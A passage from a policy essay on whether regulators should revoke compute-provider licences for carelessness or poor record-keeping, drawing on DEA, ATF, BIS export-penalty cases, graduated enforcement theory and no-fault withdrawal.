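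The last row of the table creates a difficulty. Under *18 U.S.C. § 843 Licenses and User Permits*, the Attorney General "shall issue" an explosives licence to a qualified applicant who has not willfully violated the chapter or its regulations. A dealer who lost a licence over an innocent mistake could therefore reapply at once and, if otherwise qualified, would have to be given a new one. The court in *Rich v. United States* thought this cycle pointless for guns. In effect, revoking an explosives licence for carelessness only suspends it until the holder has reapplied. The drafters of a compute statute would need to decide whether carelessness should also count against the next application, because otherwise the power to revoke for it would mean little.

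Renting out chips isn't protected by constitutional rights like those behind the gun rule, so the explosives rule is arguably the closer model for a compute licence.

### Drug registrations and the public interest

DEA may suspend or revoke a registration, as a drug licence is called, if the holder has acted in a way that makes it "inconsistent with the public interest". The D.C. Circuit's *Peter F. Kelly, D.P.M. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2018) lists the five factors that DEA must consider for a doctor:

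- the recommendation of the state licensing board
- the doctor's experience with controlled drugs
- any convictions under drug laws
- compliance with those laws
- other conduct that may threaten public health and safety

None of the factors requires a particular state of mind. For distributors of precursor chemicals, which are used to make illegal drugs, the first factor is whether the company maintains effective controls against diversion. The D.C. Circuit (2009) set this out in a case about Novelty, a distributor whose registration DEA had revoked.

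Record-keeping is usually treated as a compliance matter. *Challenging a DEA Order to Show Cause Based on Poor Recordkeeping* (Eddy, 2026), a guide for doctors facing revocation, describes DEA's usual theory that letting a practice stay registered is against the public interest if it can't reliably account for its drugs. The duties are simple. In one decision, DEA faulted a doctor who had no receipts for the drugs he had acquired and had not counted his stock when he started or every two years afterwards. He was required to keep the receipts for two years.

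DEA explained most plainly why carelessness can justify revocation in the case of Paul Caragine, a New Jersey doctor who had prescribed large amounts of painkillers to patients showing signs of abuse. He kept no file on two of them. Caragine argued that he had been unaware of his errors and had no improper motive. DEA's acting deputy administrator replied in the decision (Federal Register, 1998) that even innocent misconduct can justify revocation, because careless handling "creates the opportunity for diversion". A compute regulator could apply the same reasoning to an operator that never asked who owned its customers.

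Yet Caragine got his registration. The 18 patients in question were a tiny part of the more than 15,000 he had seen in 20 years, they had real medical problems, and he had chosen to take a course in handling patients who seek drugs. DEA dealt with his carelessness by attaching conditions to the registration. For at least a year he could handle controlled drugs only for hospital in-patients. For two years after that he had to keep a log of every controlled drug he prescribed, administered or dispensed, and show it to DEA on request.

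### Accepting responsibility and fixing the fault

Once DEA has made its initial case, the burden shifts to the holder to show that it can be trusted. A corrective plan therefore matters a great deal, and DEA must tell the holder that it can submit one. Eddy advises doctors to back the plan with evidence such as new policies, training and audit procedures. Promises alone may not be enough. In the *Alra* case, on FindLaw, DEA turned down a company that had failed for years to comply and still had the same people in charge, reasoning that "practice is more important than promise". The court upheld the decision. DEA's *Creekbend Community Pharmacy; Decision and Order* (2021) shows that silence also counts against the holder.

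Jeffery Becker, an Ohio dentist, lost his registrations partly because he didn't fix the record-keeping problems DEA had found. According to DEA's *Jeffery J. Becker, D.D.S., and Jeffery J. Becker, D.D.S., Affordable Care* (2012), he lacked purchase records and official order forms for some of the most tightly controlled drugs, and gave no evidence that he had dealt with the problem. He had also left drugs in open bins but had stopped by the time of DEA's inspection, and DEA's administrator wrote that the storage violations alone would not have supported revocation. DEA gave the most weight to a different violation, which Becker blamed on confusion about the law: he kept giving patients controlled drugs at an office he had never registered, even after DEA had served him with formal charges.

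This approach suits a compute licence in one respect. A regulator needs to know whether next year's files will be complete, and a holder's response to the first inspection is good evidence of that. But the approach also pressures holders to confess. A provider that believes BIS has misread an unclear rule has to choose between contesting the point and appearing contrite. A fair version would ask the provider to fix its records while letting it dispute whether the old ones broke the law.

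### Has DEA revoked for bad records alone?

An administrative law judge accepted that record-keeping violations alone can support revocation in the case of Odette Campbell, a Texas doctor who lacked receipt records for one drug and inventories and dispensing logs for two others. But he thought revocation disproportionate because the lapses covered a fairly short period and nobody had shown that any drugs went astray, so he recommended training and a year of quarterly logs instead (Federal Register, 2015). Peter Kelly, the podiatrist in the 2018 case, had failed to take an opening inventory and kept an incomplete one later. DEA suspended him for a year, but said it would have imposed that suspension solely because he kept a clerk on for five weeks after discovering that she had used his registration number for prescription fraud.

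The hardest case for DEA involved Kathy Morall, a Denver psychiatrist who ran a weight-loss practice. After her landlord evicted her in 1998, she moved the practice to her home, where investigators found drugs in an unlocked box with loose pills and trash. She sent them incomplete records that she had reconstructed from memory and some notes. She called her own record-keeping "abysmal" and explained that she had been ill and depressed while her father and several friends died. DEA's deputy administrator said that the records alone might have merited a lesser penalty, but revoked her registration after concluding that Morall had lied to investigators.

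In *Kathy A. Morall, M.D. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2005), the court threw out DEA's revocation of Dr. Morall's registration. Judge Edwards wrote that DEA had ignored testimony in her favour and the hearing judge's credibility findings. He added that revocation would have been unwarranted even on DEA's version of the facts, because DEA had let doctors keep their registrations after similar and much worse conduct.

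Judge Henderson agreed with the result but not with that last point. In her separate opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Morall v. Drug Enforcement Administration*, she argued that flagrant record-keeping violations such as Morall's were serious enough to justify revocation. She cited DEA's 1996 decision against a drug-disposal company. The company's first inventory failed to account for 500 controlled substances, and an investigator couldn't match its records to its stock. It resembles a compute provider more than the doctors do, since its business was handling dangerous goods for others. But it had also left some of the most tightly controlled drugs unsecured, so its case wasn't only about bad records either.

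DEA's power to revoke over records is therefore well established, but in these cases it revoked a registration only when it had also found something else, such as lies, unsecured drugs or an unregistered office. Courts give DEA wide discretion to go further. In July, the D.C. Circuit (2026) upheld another revocation under the same deferential standard, which asks only whether the decision was arbitrary or lacked substantial evidence. A gun dealer, by contrast, can have a court decide the matter afresh.

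### Exports and the five-year file

Export records also help determine whether a shipment needed a licence at all. Since that can depend on the buyer's ultimate parent, Mondaq advises exporters to establish ownership and keep their records for at least five years. A Malaysian customer with a Malaysian parent and one with a Chinese parent may sign identical contracts for identical chips, and only the ownership file would show which shipment needed a licence.

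The long retention period matters because investigators may not discover ownership until years later. If an operator deletes its 2027 customer files in 2029 and a restricted company then releases a model it trained in 2027, investigators may be unable to find out whose chips it used.

The November 2026 rule's presumption against suppliers that lack information about a data centre is close to what defenders of revoking licences over record-keeping failures want. It is milder, though, because it can hold up a shipment without BIS revoking a licence.

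### From a late entry to a false one

Some record-keeping failures deprive a regulator of more information than others. The regulator can still use a late entry, although a record made afterwards is weaker evidence than one made at the time. Morall's records were reconstructed afterwards, and she said she had never claimed otherwise. A wrong entry misleads whoever relies on it, but an inspector can often find the error by checking other documents. If an operator's customer file names one parent company and the contract names another, the inspector can ask about the discrepancy.

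A missing class of records is more serious, because no single document can show what the missing ones would have contained. In the *Volkman* case, an extreme example, DEA agents found no inventories and no dispensing logs for 2004 at the Tri-State clinic, according to the opinion on Justia. DEA concluded that the clinic couldn't account for more than a million tablets or other units. A compute provider with no access logs for a whole year would be in a similar position.

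Refusing an inspection stops the regulator from finding out even what records exist. It differs from asking for time to consult a lawyer, as Morall did when she worried that handing over records might breach her patients' privacy. Destroying records removes evidence that the holder once had. Falsifying them is worse in one respect, because a convincing false record gives an inspector less reason to keep looking than an empty folder does.

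A regulator has good reason to treat refusing an inspection, destroying records and falsifying them as grave violations even when nothing has been diverted. Suppose a provider would lose its licence for diversion but would only be fined for deleting its access logs. A provider that has diverted computing power and expects an inspection would then do better to delete the logs and pay the fine. To remove that incentive, the penalty for deliberately destroying records must be at least as severe as the penalty for the worst violation they could have shown. The same reasoning applies to refusing an inspection and falsifying records.

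DEA applies the same reasoning to applications. DEA (2025) found that an applicant had falsely answered "no" when a form asked whether they had ever surrendered a registration for cause or faced action against a professional licence. In a separate case, DEA (2025) described material falsification as "ample grounds" for refusing a registration, without needing to consider whether the applicant also lacked state authority to handle drugs. DEA relies on the answers to decide whom to trust, so a false answer damages the system even if the applicant has not yet handled any drugs.

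These three are usually deliberate, so a willfulness rule would generally cover them too. An operator whose system wipes its logs every 90 days to save storage space hasn't destroyed evidence on purpose, although the same setting would be hard to excuse after a written warning. The main difference between the two rules arises when a class of records is missing and nobody can explain why. The holder then keeps the licence under a willfulness rule unless the regulator proves knowledge or indifference, while the record-keeping rule can allow revocation for the gap alone.

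### Which records matter for a compute provider

A compute regulator would need to say in advance which records are important enough to put a licence at risk. Five kinds stand out.

| Record | Question it answers | What a regulator could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Customer ownership | Does a restricted company own or control the customer? | Public company registers, where they exist |
| Computing power sold to each customer, and in total | Has supply to restricted companies passed the threshold? | Invoices, in part |
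| Location of chips | Are the licensed chips where they should be? | A physical count |
| Access logs | Which accounts used the chips, when and from where? | Very little |
| Copies of model weights | Who holds a copy, and on which machines? | Very little |

Providers already hold some of this information, including billing details and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests that providers could probably use these to measure how much computing power a job consumed and to tell whether it was training a large model. Without access to a customer's code and data, providers could not see what data the customer trained on or whether it had run a particular safety test. A licence shouldn't depend on records that a provider cannot make.

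Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, note that providers bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into a total number of operations. A missing usage record is therefore hard to explain, because a provider has to measure usage to bill for it. A missing ownership record is easier to explain innocently, since a provider can bill a customer for years without knowing who owns it.

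BIS could not always tell from invoices, though, whether a customer had exceeded the threshold in its rule. Suppose a Chinese customer pays for 500,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. It could have run about 694 chips around the clock, which is 11.1 million TPP at the H100 rate and under the threshold, or 1,000 chips for 500 hours, which is 16 million TPP and well over it. The bill would be the same in both cases, so BIS would need a record of how many chips the customer could use at once.

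An inventory can reveal that a box of tablets was stolen, but even a perfect one cannot reveal that someone copied model weights, because the original stays in place. A register of authorised copies is therefore useful only alongside logs of who opened the files and how much data left the machines. BIS no longer requires a licence specifically for weights, so these records would matter mainly under a future scheme.

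### Does this punish paperwork?

The natural objection is that a licence exists to prevent diversion, so revoking it over missing files punishes the holder for something other than diversion. Morall's case supports this objection. DEA's audit found thousands of doses missing over about 13 months. But its investigator admitted under questioning that ordinary treatment could easily explain the shortage if Morall was treating 17 patients at about two pills a day each, as she testified. At that rate her patients would have taken nearly 14,000 pills (17 × 2 × 406 days). Investigators had spoken to only one patient, who didn't deny receiving medication from her.

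Defenders reply that the lack of records is itself the danger, because the gap would have looked the same if she had sold the pills. This is partly right, but it assumes that no other evidence could show whether she had. DEA could have called the other patients. Eddy advises doctors to ask whether the gaps show a real inability to account for drugs, or whether other records could fill them. A compute regulator should ask the same before revoking, and count the provider's help in rebuilding the record in its favour. If the access logs are gone and no other evidence exists, the defenders' reply is much stronger.

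The seriousness of a record-keeping failure also depends on how much the missing records could have revealed. The Malaysian operator lacks ownership records for four of its sixty customers. If those four rent a total of 700 chips, they receive 11.2 million TPP, so even if a Chinese company owns all four, the operator is under the threshold, provided that none of the other fifty-six is restricted. If they rent 1,200 chips, they receive 19.2 million TPP, and whether the operator crossed the threshold depends on who owns them. The computing power rented to customers with missing records is therefore a better guide than the number of missing records. Using it also answers much of the worry that large providers will always have hundreds of wrong entries, because most of those entries could not change whether a provider crossed the threshold. The test wouldn't work for customers whom BIS bars from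 receiving any chips, since even one missing file could matter for them.

Even a serious gap in records can't fairly count against a licence holder if the duty was unclear. Becker won on this point. DEA had accused him of pouring leftover sedatives down the sink without notifying the agency, but its regulation said only that a person wanting to dispose of drugs "may request assistance". DEA's administrator held that the government must make its rules clear, and that a dentist has no duty to ask what an ambiguous rule means. BIS would have the same problem if it tried to revoke a licence because an operator kept no combined tally of chips for unrelated Chinese customers, when it hadn't said whether those chips count together.

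In a recent pharmacy case, Laura Neumann, a Louisiana pharmacist, testified that she had asked patients and their doctor about suspicious combinations of drugs and was satisfied with the answers, but she had made no note of this for the prescriptions at issue. The DEA's hearing judge gave her testimony little weight, and the DEA revoked the pharmacy's registration. A federal appeals court set that decision aside in February 2026. Judge Willett (2026), in *Neumann's Pharmacy, L.L.C. v. Drug Enforcement Administration*, explained that the DEA had relied on a regulation against knowingly filling invalid prescriptions, but had found neither that the prescriptions were invalid when the doctor wrote them nor that Neumann knew they were.

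The government pointed out that the revocation statute itself requires no particular state of mind. The court found this irrelevant because DEA had relied on the narrower regulation, and it sent the case back for DEA to consider whether a correct reading of that regulation, or another ground, supported revocation. A compute regulator could avoid the same mistake by writing a separate duty to record each ownership check and citing that duty when a record is missing. It would then have to justify revoking a licence for the missing record itself, without implying that the operator knew its customer was Chinese.

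## The case for graduated penalties with revocation last

A regulator that can't justify revoking a licence over a missing record may still be able to justify a warning or a fine. Supporters of graduated penalties want the regulator to start with these, and to revoke the licence only when they have failed or the breach is too serious for a lesser penalty. A holder could still lose its licence for carelessness or bad record-keeping, though rarely the first time, and the decision would depend largely on what it did after the previous warning.

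### The enforcement pyramid

Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, gave this idea its best-known form in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They drew enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, where most cases should begin and end, an official explains the rule and tries to persuade the company to follow it. If persuasion fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then seeks a fine, then prosecutes, then suspends the licence, and finally, at the tip, revokes it. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down to milder measures.

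Each step is credible because a harsher one can follow. When BIS asks the Malaysian operator for its four missing ownership records, the operator has a reason to reply if it expects a warning letter otherwise, and a reason to heed the letter if it expects a fine. Revocation is the last step, so the regulator must be able and willing to carry it out. If operators believed that BIS would never revoke a large provider's licence, they would take suspensions less seriously, and in turn fines.

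Ayres and Braithwaite also argued that a regulator with only a drastic penalty is weaker than it looks. Politicians and courts won't let it close a business over a small breach, so businesses learn that small breaches go unpunished. ATF is close to this position with gun dealers because for most breaches it can only warn or revoke. If it had been able to issue fines, it could have penalised Arrowhead Pawn in the years between the shop's repeat violations and the 2021 policy.

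Starting with light penalties also helps a regulator learn why an operator's records are missing. An operator that lost its files in an office move will look for them when asked. One that skipped ownership checks to save money will probably start making them once a fine costs more than the checks. An operator secretly working for a restricted company may do neither, which would give BIS better grounds for a severe penalty than the missing records alone.

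Persuasion needs staff, however. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that penalties for export violations are rising while government training and outreach have slowed, which is close to the opposite of what Ayres and Braithwaite recommended.

### Marginal deterrence

Cesare Beccaria, the eighteenth-century Italian reformer, observed that if two crimes of unequal harm carry the same punishment, nothing deters people from the worse one when it offers a greater advantage. The economist George Stigler later used the term "marginal deterrence" for the incentive to commit the lesser crime instead.

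Suppose a provider would lose $100 million if BIS revoked its licence. It discovers that it has let restricted customers use 30 chips too many, and a restricted company then offers it a deal for another 1,000 chips, worth $15 million in profit. The provider estimates a 30% chance that BIS will catch it, whether or not it takes the deal. If BIS revokes the licence for any breach, the provider's expected loss is $30 million either way, so the deal adds $15 million in profit at no extra risk. If BIS instead fines the provider $1 million for the small breach and revokes the licence only for the larger one, the expected loss without the deal is $0.3 million. Taking the deal would raise it to $30 million, so the provider should refuse.

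A larger breach is usually easier to detect, so even a rule that revoked licences for every breach would somewhat deter a second, larger one. The argument is still a reason not to treat all breaches alike, and it partly applies to a rule that revokes licences only for willful breaches. Such a rule spares a provider that committed a breach by accident, but a gun dealer who has willfully left a sales record blank can already lose the licence, and so has less to lose by selling to a felon.

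### How BIS chooses a response

BIS already has most of the steps in the pyramid. In BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766*, its guidance on settling civil cases, the agency lists responses that include

- closing the case without action,
- a warning letter, often for a minor or technical violation by a company that tried to comply,
- a settlement without a fine, in which BIS suspends a denial order on conditions such as staff training,
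- a fine, and
- a denial order, which BIS can limit to certain goods, destinations or customers.

BIS can refer a case for prosecution, but it writes that many apparent violations are isolated, or come from a good-faith misreading or simple carelessness. It can often close these with no action or a warning letter, unless there are aggravating factors. An operator that misunderstood how to count two unrelated Chinese customers would have a good claim to that treatment.

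Licence revocation has no fixed place in this order. BIS may revise, suspend or revoke a licence over an "apparent violation", which it defines to include a possible one. It could therefore revoke the Malaysian operator's licence before deciding whether to fine the operator. Congress has also exempted most export-control functions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including the section that gives careless holders of other licences a chance to comply before revocation. BIS therefore has a range of graduated penalties but no duty to apply them in order. This helps in an emergency, but it gives a holder much less assurance than a statute that made revocation the last step.

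### How BIS calculates a fine

BIS last amended the guidance in September 2024. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Final Rule on Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024) describes the change as expanding the agency's discretion to impose higher fines. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations showed the same penalty table in August 2026.

BIS first decides whether the case is "egregious", meaning a particularly serious violation that calls for a strong response. It gives most weight to whether the company acted willfully or recklessly, whether its managers knew of the conduct, and how much the conduct harmed or could have harmed the aims of export control. BIS also gives substantial weight to "factor D", which it calls individual characteristics, such as the company's size and experience. In the current list, though, factor D is the failure to disclose a significant violation and individual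 characteristics are factor E, so a company can't be sure which of the two BIS means.

The next step is to ask whether the company itself disclosed the violation. The two answers put the case in one of four cells, each with a ceiling on the base penalty. In two of the cells, the ceiling depends on the statutory maximum, which is the greater of a fixed sum per violation and twice the value of the transaction. An inflation adjustment raised the fixed sum from $364,992 in 2024 to $374,474 in 2025. It stayed there in 2026 because a government shutdown left no inflation figure for October 2025 and the Office of Management and Budget cancelled the year's adjustment, as Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* explains.

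Suppose a supplier sends servers worth $2 million to the Malaysian data centre without the required licence. The last column covers the same violation for a $20,000 shipment, where the fixed sum matters.

| Type of case | Ceiling for the base penalty | $2,000,000 shipment | $20,000 shipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not egregious, self-disclosed | Half the transaction value | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| Not egregious, not self-disclosed | The transaction value | $2,000,000 | $20,000 |
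| Egregious, self-disclosed | Half the statutory maximum | $2,000,000 | $187,237 |
| Egregious, not self-disclosed | The statutory maximum | $4,000,000 | $374,474 |

For the large shipment, a supplier that deliberately broke the rule and reported it faces the same maximum penalty as a careless supplier that didn't report its violation. That leniency may be justified because BIS depends on companies to report violations it can't detect, and it can still refer the deliberate supplier for prosecution. For the small shipment, a finding that an undisclosed violation is egregious raises the maximum penalty almost nineteenfold, so most of the argument will be about fault and harm.

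BIS then raises or lowers the figure within the statutory maximum. It would lower the figure if the supplier stopped the shipments at once, traced the cause and retrained staff, and raise it if the supplier deliberately hid a significant violation that its own compliance team had found. BIS also considers whether it would probably have granted a licence if the supplier had applied. That will be hard to judge under the remote-access rule until BIS explains how it weighs applications.

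Several breaches that come from one mistake don't necessarily multiply the penalty. If a supplier puts a chip in the wrong category, it may ship without a licence and also make two false statements on its export filing. BIS generally treats these violations as related. But unrelated violations suggest that the company's controls don't work. BIS says it may seek a denial order for repeated unlicensed exports even if a single one would have brought only a fine.

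These calculations suit unlicensed shipments better than missing records, which have no sale price. If documents don't establish a transaction's value, BIS may use the market value of the goods or the benefit to the company, and for leased goods it generally uses the value of the lease. It seems unsettled whether renting out chips over a network counts as a lease. If it does, the fine for the four empty folders could depend on what those customers paid, a reasonable measure of how much computing power the missing records concern.

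### What chip-technology companies have paid

Cadence, a California company that makes chip-design software and hardware, settled with BIS in July 2025 and admitted 61 violations. In 56 of them, its Chinese subsidiary had supplied about $45 million of technology to an alias of a Chinese military university on the Entity List. According to BIS, an employee warned colleagues in 2015 to be careful what they called the customer because the subject was "too sensitive". Technicians later visited equipment on the university's campus.

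BIS fined Cadence $95.3 million and credited half of that against a criminal fine. Cadence also agreed to plead guilty, and the Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025) puts the combined total at more than $140.6 million. The company kept its export privileges. BIS required two audits and made any export licence conditional on Cadence paying the fine and completing the audits. If Cadence fails to meet these conditions, the consequences could include denial of its export privileges (DLA Piper, 2025).

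Applied Materials, which makes machines for chip factories, paid far more for what it said was a misunderstanding. After BIS restricted sales to SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, the company sent partly built machines to its South Korean subsidiary for assembly and testing, and then on to SMIC without a licence. Its trade staff had applied a test from customs law that does not appear in the EAR and concluded that the work in Korea made the machines foreign goods. In its *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026), BIS called that conclusion mistaken and charged the company with 56 violations, none of which required proof that it knew it was breaking the law.

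The fine was $252.5 million, twice the value of the goods and the most the statute allows. In a case that isn't egregious, the base penalty could not have exceeded about $126 million, so BIS must have judged this one egregious or raised the base considerably. BIS had some reason to be severe, because the day after it told the company that it needed a licence for these machines, a manager wrote that staff had to "go into hyper drive" on the Korean plan. Fines at the maximum are still uncommon, and settlements are often much lower, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* (2026).

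Applied Materials also kept its privileges, but under a clearer threat of losing them. BIS imposed a three-year denial order and suspended it on condition that the company pays on time and completes two audits. If the company fails either condition, BIS can activate the order and revoke its licences. In 2018, BIS activated a similar suspended order against ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company.

Exyte's settlement shows how disclosure can reduce a penalty. The German engineering company reported that its Shanghai affiliate had caused the transfer of $2.85 million of equipment to SMIC. It paid $1.5 million, against a maximum of $5.7 million, according to Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty On German Company* (2026). The base penalty in the mildest category of case is capped at half the transaction value, and Exyte paid slightly more than that. It had to pay within 75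 days to keep its export privileges.

Coastal, a maker of semiconductor equipment, sold brushes and related products worth $400,088 to SMIC companies. BIS fined it $1.7 million, more than four times the value of those sales, which is possible because the fixed sum applies to each violation. BIS then suspended the fine for a year because the company had shown limited ability to pay, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles with Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer* (2026).

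Cadence, Applied Materials and Exyte all kept their export privileges. Supporters of the pyramid would say it worked, because BIS obtained money, audits and admissions without closing anyone's business, while sceptics would say that large companies never receive the most severe penalty. It is too early to tell who is right, because the last audit reports from Cadence and Applied Materials aren't due until 2028.

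### Fault in other penalty systems

US money-laundering law penalises carelessness separately from willful violations. Under 31 U.S.C. 5321, part of the Bank Secrecy Act, a bank that negligently breaks a reporting or record-keeping rule faces a fine of up to $500 per violation, and a pattern of negligence can bring a further fine of up to $50,000. For most willful violations, the maximum is the greater of $25,000 or the amount involved in the transaction, capped at $100,000. Inflation adjustments have since raised these statutory amounts. Penalties for repeated willful violations can total far more, but even TD Bank, which pleaded guilty in 2024 and paid about $3 billion, kept its banking licence.

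The middle tier, a penalty for patterns of negligence, would be useful for regulating computing power. A provider that misses one ownership check has probably made a mistake, but one that misses them for eighteen months has a compliance system that doesn't work. The middle tier lets the regulator penalize the repeated failures more heavily without having to prove they were willful.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has used fines to punish a record-keeping failure that was widespread in the industry it regulates. Brokers and investment advisers must keep certain business communications, but their staff, including supervisors, had been discussing business on WhatsApp and other private channels that the firms didn't archive. In its enforcement results for fiscal 2024, the SEC reported that it had charged more than 100 firms since December 2021, resulting in over $2 billion in penalties.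 The settlements typically combined a fine with a censure, an order not to repeat the violation, and changes to the firm's compliance procedures, but none revoked a firm's registration.

The missing messages were a whole class of records, lost over years, and the SEC may never learn what some of them contained. If record-keeping failures had led automatically to revocation, many of the largest firms on Wall Street might have lost their licences. The SEC also varied penalties according to how firms responded. In 2024 it did not fine Qatalyst Partners, an investment bank that had reported its own violations, cooperated and fixed the problem. But regulators could inspect many other records at these firms, while a compute provider without access logs may have nothing comparable.

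The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) combines harm and fault in one scale. It assigns many violations to one of four severity levels, from I (the most serious) to IV, and generally considers fines for levels I to III. Willfulness, which includes careless disregard of a requirement as well as deliberate violation, can raise the severity. A faulty maintenance record might therefore be a level IV violation if a technician forgot an entry and a more serious one if the technician made the entry up. The NRC can also modify, suspend or revoke a licence by order, so a plant's right to operate does not depend only on the severity level of its violations.

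The European Union's AI Act separates the two powers more sharply. The European Commission may fine a provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To fine a provider for breaching the Act's duties, the Commission must find that it acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission may also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the article granting this power does not mention fault. A careful provider could therefore avoid a fine but still have to take its model off the market.

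### When a fine is only a cost of business

Companies may treat fines as a business cost. Suppose a chip seller makes a 40% profit on an illegal sale and would be fined twice the sale's value if caught. If the chance of being caught is below 20%, the expected fine is less than the profit, so the sale is still worth making. If BIS treats the case as non-egregious and fines the seller only the value of the sale, that threshold rises to 40%.

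The Applied Materials case gives this objection some support. The company expected to lose $112–150 million a year in sales of these machines if SMIC bought them from competitors, and more than $1 billion a year if SMIC stopped buying from it altogether. The fine was about 1% of the company's $25.8 billion revenue in fiscal 2022. A fine at the AI Act's ceiling of 3% of turnover would have been about three times as large.

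But the company also has more to lose next time, since it could now lose its export privileges for missing a payment or audit. BIS (2026) reports that the compliance staff and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer work there. A fine in a penalty pyramid should rise if the company has been fined before, whereas a price doesn't normally rise because the buyer has paid it before. The objection that a fine is only a price is therefore strongest against a regulator that keeps fining the same company for the same breach.

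Owners may also try to escape their record by closing a company that faces severe penalties and opening a new one that would start with the lightest. BIS's guidance addresses this by letting the agency count past violations by the new firm's owners, directors and officers against it. The agency can do this only if it knows who those people are, which again depends on ownership records.

### When one breach can't be undone

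Graduated penalties are designed for repeated violations, but a single violation can be enough for a restricted company to finish training a model or for a thief to copy its weights. Warning the operator afterwards may improve its future conduct, but it won't undo the training or recover the weights.

Recent cases have moved slowly, but most of the delay had little to do with graduated penalties. Applied Materials made its first unlicensed attempt to supply SMIC from Korea in November 2020, and BIS issued its order in February 2026. Cadence's earliest violation in its dealings with the military university dates from 2015, almost ten years before the settlement. BIS would have had to discover and investigate the shipments under any rule. Even if the law had required immediate revocation, BIS could not have acted on facts that nobody had reported.

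The ladder adds delay once the regulator knows of a problem. If BIS gives the Malaysian operator 60 days to produce its records, the four customers keep their computing power for another 60 days. For this reason, Braithwaite has described starting at the bottom as a presumption that a regulator can set aside in a serious enough case. BIS could also stop service to the four customers while it waits for the records, and leave the other fifty-six alone. This would contain the danger without requiring BIS to decide how much the operator was to blame.

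### Why fines may need a jury

Graduated penalties also depend on the regulator's power to impose fines, which the US Supreme Court has limited. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the SEC had fined George Jarkesy, a hedge-fund manager, $300,000 for securities fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Court held that the Seventh Amendment entitled him to a jury. It reasoned that courts of law traditionally imposed fines meant to punish or deter, and that the SEC's charges closely resembled ordinary fraud claims.

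The Court did not rule on licence revocation. If agencies can still revoke licences in their own hearings but must go to a jury to impose a fine, revocation may become procedurally easier than a fine, even though it is the harshest step in the pyramid. A regulator short of lawyers might then threaten to revoke a licence over a breach that deserved only a fine.

A second decision has eased this problem. In June 2026, the Court voted eight to one to uphold the way the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fines telephone companies. AT&T and Verizon had challenged more than $100 million in fines for mishandling customers' location data, as JURIST's *US Supreme Court clarifies agency powers in pair of new rulings* (2026) reports. The FCC can find a company liable and set a fine, but the company need not pay unless the government sues and wins before a jury that hears the case afresh. Mayer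 Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) interprets the ruling as resting on that limited effect. Justice Thomas dissented because the carriers had paid believing in good faith that the orders were binding.

BIS's procedure looks more like the SEC's, since a contested case goes to an administrative law judge. But the Court in *Jarkesy* recognised that Congress has long let officials decide foreign commerce matters without a jury, and shipping chips without a licence is unlike an ordinary fraud claim. Courts may therefore uphold BIS's fines, although the Supreme Court hasn't decided the point. The foreign commerce argument would be weaker for a future licence to run a data centre inside the United States. Settlements avoid the question because the company agrees to pay, but a company that thinks it has a good constitutional argument can hold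 out for a smaller fine.

Congress could copy the FCC's procedure for a compute regulator. Fines would then be more legally secure but slower to collect, and the regulator might threaten a provider's licence to make it pay before trial. To prevent this, Congress could also copy 47 U.S.C. 504(c), which bars the FCC from using a notice of a proposed fine against a company in other proceedings unless the company has paid or a court has finally ordered it to. A compute provider could then contest a fine without the unproven charge counting against its licence.

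## The case for withdrawing a licence on grounds of danger, without fault

A compute provider can follow every rule and still become dangerous to license. Suppose the Malaysian data centre has complete ownership records for all sixty customers and stays well under the threshold. American intelligence officers then learn that a technician who services its cooling system works for a Chinese military institute and can reach the machines that hold a customer's model weights. Nobody at the company knew, and ordinary checks would not have revealed it. BIS would find no willful violation, missing record or other fault to cite in a warning letter.

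Supporters of no-fault withdrawal think BIS should be able to withdraw a licence even when the holder is not at fault. BIS grants a licence because it judges the risk acceptable on the facts it has, and that judgement can change if the facts do. The Federal Aviation Administration already has a similar power over aircraft. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two of them crashed, and American carriers that had done nothing wrong could not use theirs for 20 months.

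On this view, the regulator withdraws a licence to stop a danger, not to punish the holder, so it can do so even when the holder is innocent. The same reasoning limits the regulator. It should stop only the dangerous activity, and only while the danger lasts. It also has no grounds for holding the episode against the holder in a later application.

Waiting for proof can cost more than acting without it. If suspending a provider costs it and its customers $2 million a day, a 45-day suspension costs $90 million. When the possible loss is $1 billion, the suspension is worth that cost if it lowers the probability of the loss by more than 9 percentage points. A regulator could therefore be right to act on a danger that will probably never materialise. But if the probability is 10% each time, nine in ten suspensions will cost providers and their customers $90 million to prevent a disaster that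 would not have happened. The calculation does not justify making them bear that cost instead of the public.

### Export licences that end without a violation

BIS can already revoke an export licence on grounds of danger, without finding the holder at fault. Section 750.8 of the EAR makes every export licence subject to revision, suspension or revocation, in whole or in part, without notice. The section requires no violation, not even the "apparent violation" mentioned in BIS's penalty guidance, and sets no standard of danger.

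The State Department, which licenses arms exports, can revoke a licence for almost any reason. Under 22 CFR 126.7 it may revoke, suspend or amend a licence without prior notice if it believes that someone has broken the rules. It may also do so if it thinks this would further world peace, national security or foreign policy, or is "otherwise advisable". It must explain its decision as specifically as security and foreign policy permit, and the holder has 30 days to ask it to reconsider.

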